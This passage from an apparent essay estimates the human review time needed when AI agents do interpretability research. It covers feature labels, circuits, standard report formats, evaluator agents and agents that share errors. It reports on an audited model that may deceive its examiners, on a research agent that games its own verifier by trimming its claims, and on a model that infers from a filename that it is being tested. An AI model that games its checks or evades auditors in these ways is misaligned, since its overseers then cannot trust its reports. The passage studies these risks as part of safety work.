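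John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, disagrees with the general claim. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he expects that if he researched almost any object in his house in depth, such as his keyboard, desk or fridge, he would find a flaw he hadn't noticed and would have paid to avoid. Manufacturers have little reason to fix such flaws because buyers don't know what to look for. Wentworth expects the same problem when people delegate research to AI, with the delegator's own ignorance as a major bottleneck.

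One reply under his post says that a buyer has limited time and only needs something good enough, even if an expert with unlimited time could find faults. That seems right for someone buying a desk, but less so for a finding that other researchers will build on. Another commenter observes that people doing the work can stick to methods they understand, while people checking it have to deal with whatever methods were used, as happens when reviewing unfamiliar code. For example, a researcher would patch an attention head with a library they know, but an agent may have written its own version.

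*Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to do* gives an example in which experience didn't help much. In 2021, many people followed a debate between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano about how suddenly AI would advance, and couldn't tell who was right. Readers of research done by AI could have the same difficulty if there are reasonable points on every side.

According to Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), how much review time limits automation depends on the kind of research. Work is easiest to judge when it aims to improve a number. "Normal science" is harder to judge, but scientists have a good record of doing so because they can run experiments and check the mathematics. People have a much weaker record of judging conceptual research, such as the Yudkowsky–Christiano debate, where they can only think about the arguments. Carlsmith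 thinks a lot of alignment research is normal science.

Interpretability seems to do well by these criteria. Carlsmith says neuroscience progresses more slowly because researchers have limited experimental access to the brain, but an interpretability researcher can read and change every activation in a network. However, his evidence concerns what scientific fields achieve over decades, so it doesn't show that one reviewer will reach the right verdict in two hours.

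Carlsmith also partly answers Leike's argument about human researchers. People judge a colleague's work partly by what they know about the colleague, including whether that person is trying to get the right answer. Reviewers have less evidence of this kind about an agent, so the same report may need closer inspection when an agent wrote it.

### Labels, circuits and hidden behaviours

Leike's claim holds for most feature labels, because reading a few passages and comparing them with a label is quicker than working out the pattern. Suppose that writing a label by hand takes 20 minutes, checking one takes five, and 62% pass, the rate in Parkhamchuk and Payne's sample. If each label needs almost no set-up, the speed-up is 0.62 × 20/5, or about 2.5.

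Delphi's label for feature 11 fits Wentworth's account better, because a reviewer who doesn't know that some features concern the output has no reason to look beyond the passages. An automatic score is the kind of number that Carlsmith considers easy to judge, but here the wrong label scored higher.

Claims within a single report on a circuit can differ in how hard they are to check. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, and an agent may have to search through all of them to find one that matters. Checking that finding is easier, because a reviewer only has to disable that head and measure the effect. Checking that the head "copies names" is harder, because the reviewer has to think of other explanations and ways to test them, which is much of what the agent was supposed to do. A comment under Wentworth's post describes the same difficulty with a biology paper, where a reader can look for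 obviously invented data but often doesn't have enough information to tell whether the result is right. Unlike that reader, an interpretability reviewer can run a new experiment on the same network.

A report of a specific hidden behaviour is probably the best case for Leike's argument, because comparing the model with a control is much quicker than searching for the behaviour. A report that the model hides nothing is one of the worst cases, because the reviewer would have to repeat the search, so r approaches H. The audited model may also be trying to deceive its examiners, which is one of Leike's exceptions, and Carlsmith agrees that people need stricter evaluation when an AI might be trying to deceive them.

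### Three ways to shorten review

**Standard report formats** save time because reviewers know where to find the plan, the code and the results. The saving is hard to estimate. Bai and colleagues' agent reports already had a standard format, so the 2.3 hours include its benefit. Their reviewers took about an hour longer on human repositories, which had no common format but also contained more code. If the format accounted for the whole difference, it would reduce the human time per finding from 8.7 hours to 6.6.

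Reviewers who use a checklist risk checking only the items on it. Bai and colleagues mention that MechEvalAgent found even more problems when they didn't give it the checklist. This observation was informal, but it suggests leaving reviewers some time to look for problems without one.

**Evaluator agents** could save much more. In the FactReview study, people spent 74% less time reviewing a paper when they had an evaluator's report. The same reduction would cut 2.3 hours to 0.6 and raise the speed-up on a 40-hour finding to 12.5 times, although nobody has shown that it carries over to interpretability. Evaluators may also help people catch more errors. Leike's 2022 post cites an OpenAI experiment in which people found 50% more flaws when they had a model's critiques, though Leike notes that the task wasn't hard for people. If a similar gain raised the 60% catch rate to 90%, 9% of accepted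 findings would be wrong instead of 29%. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk on this kind of assistance, Leike said that nobody really knew how well most of the proposed methods worked and that researchers should build prototypes to find out.

An evaluator becomes less trustworthy if the research agent can use it before submitting its report. In *When Can You Trust an Agent's Own Verifier?*, Lee, Kim and Park (2026) studied an agent that designed machine-learning systems and explained its choices. When the agent claimed that an input feature mattered, their verifier removed that feature, retrained the system and measured the drop in accuracy. The score was roughly an average over all the agent's claims, so an agent with two important claims out of eight could quadruple its score by deleting the other six.

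The agent didn't discover this trick during its search, even when the score counted heavily, but it did shorten its list when the researchers explained the scoring and told it to make fewer claims. On four of the six datasets, letting the agent test features before submitting led it to make fewer claims, and a larger share of them passed. But its explanations also became less faithful on data it hadn't seen, and the scores available during the run didn't reflect this.

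These results are preliminary. Lee and colleagues used one model and three random seeds, and the way their verifier scores small systems may explain part of the decline. Two runs with identical settings could also differ more than twofold in faithfulness. Still, an interpretability agent that can test its drafts with a faithfulness or detection score can likewise keep whichever ones pass. A reviewer can guard against this with little effort by holding back some test prompts.

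**Reviewing only the findings that people will use** saves the most time when few findings matter. Reviewing 100 reports takes 230 hours, plus 100 hours for set-up. If researchers need only 20 of them, reviewing just those cuts the total from 330 hours to 146.

The reports people want to use may be less reliable than average, because mistakes can produce exciting results. Suppose that 50 of 100 reports are false, and that 10 of the sound reports and 20 of the false ones look exciting. A reviewer who catches 60% of the false reports will accept 8 of the exciting false ones along with the 10 sound ones, so 44% of the accepted findings will be wrong.

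Bowkis and colleagues point out that if an agent chose which findings deserve review, people would have to trust its judgement of what is important. They propose having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new experiments that people can check thoroughly. A second agent would test the condensed version by trying to predict the original conclusions from it. A condensed version that conveyed those conclusions faithfully would pass this test even if they were wrong.

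It is also hard to tell when a finding is in use, because other agents may already be building on it.

### Several agents with the same blind spot

Running several agents on one question, as Goodfire does, seems to provide replication with little extra work, since one set-up can serve all the agents. A reviewer might also spend less time on conclusions they all reach. Leike suggests in a 2026 post that models could replicate the most interesting results many times.

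How much agreement is worth depends on why agents make mistakes. Suppose that each of three agents has a 30% chance of being wrong, and that all wrong agents give the same wrong answer. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong 2.7% of the time and all three are right 34.3% of the time. When they agree, the chance that they are wrong is

0.027/(0.027 + 0.343) ≈ 7%.

Now suppose that on 20% of questions, a flaw in the underlying model misleads all three. On the remaining questions, each agent errs independently 12.5% of the time, so its overall error rate is still 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 30%. When all three agree, the chance that they are wrong is

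(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125³)/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125³ + 0.8 × 0.875³) ≈ 27%.

When agents agree unanimously, 27% of their findings are still wrong, which is hardly better than the 30% error rate of a single agent. A reviewer who assumed the agents' errors were independent would expect only 7% to be wrong. Adding more agents wouldn't help, because at least 20% of questions would still mislead all of them.

The 20% figure is invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real one for interpretability agents. There are still good reasons to expect agents to share errors. Bowkis and colleagues list common weights, training data and reward models, along with methods and assumptions that many studies share. For example, three agents might all replace a head's output with zeros, or all report the published Mary-and-John mechanism from memory.

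Agents may share errors that people rarely think to check for. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", from which the model under examination could infer that it is being tested. If several auditing agents did this, they might all report that the model was harmless, and a reviewer who read only the conversations would see nothing wrong.

The problem also affects groups of findings that were each produced carefully. In another example from Bowkis and colleagues, ten papers each provide evidence that a new model isn't scheming, but all ten rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave. Someone who counts them as ten independent results will be far too confident. A reader's comment under Leike's 2026 post argues that human research groups can correct one another because they work separately and make different mistakes, and that this protection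 weakens if one model does most of the research.

Using agents built on different models should reduce the errors they share. For example, GPT-5 found a bug in Claude Sonnet 4's code for Goodfire. Some shared errors will probably remain, since different companies' models learn from many of the same papers. Varying the method gives additional protection. If one agent studies an attention head by patching its activations and another analyses its weights, a bug in the patching function can't affect both results, though both agents could still misread the literature in the same way.

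When reports share components, a team can check those components once, before reading the individual reports. If 20 reports use the same patching function and a person spends three hours testing it on a network with a known circuit, the test adds nine minutes of review time per report. It can catch an error that could have led all 20 reports to the same false conclusion.
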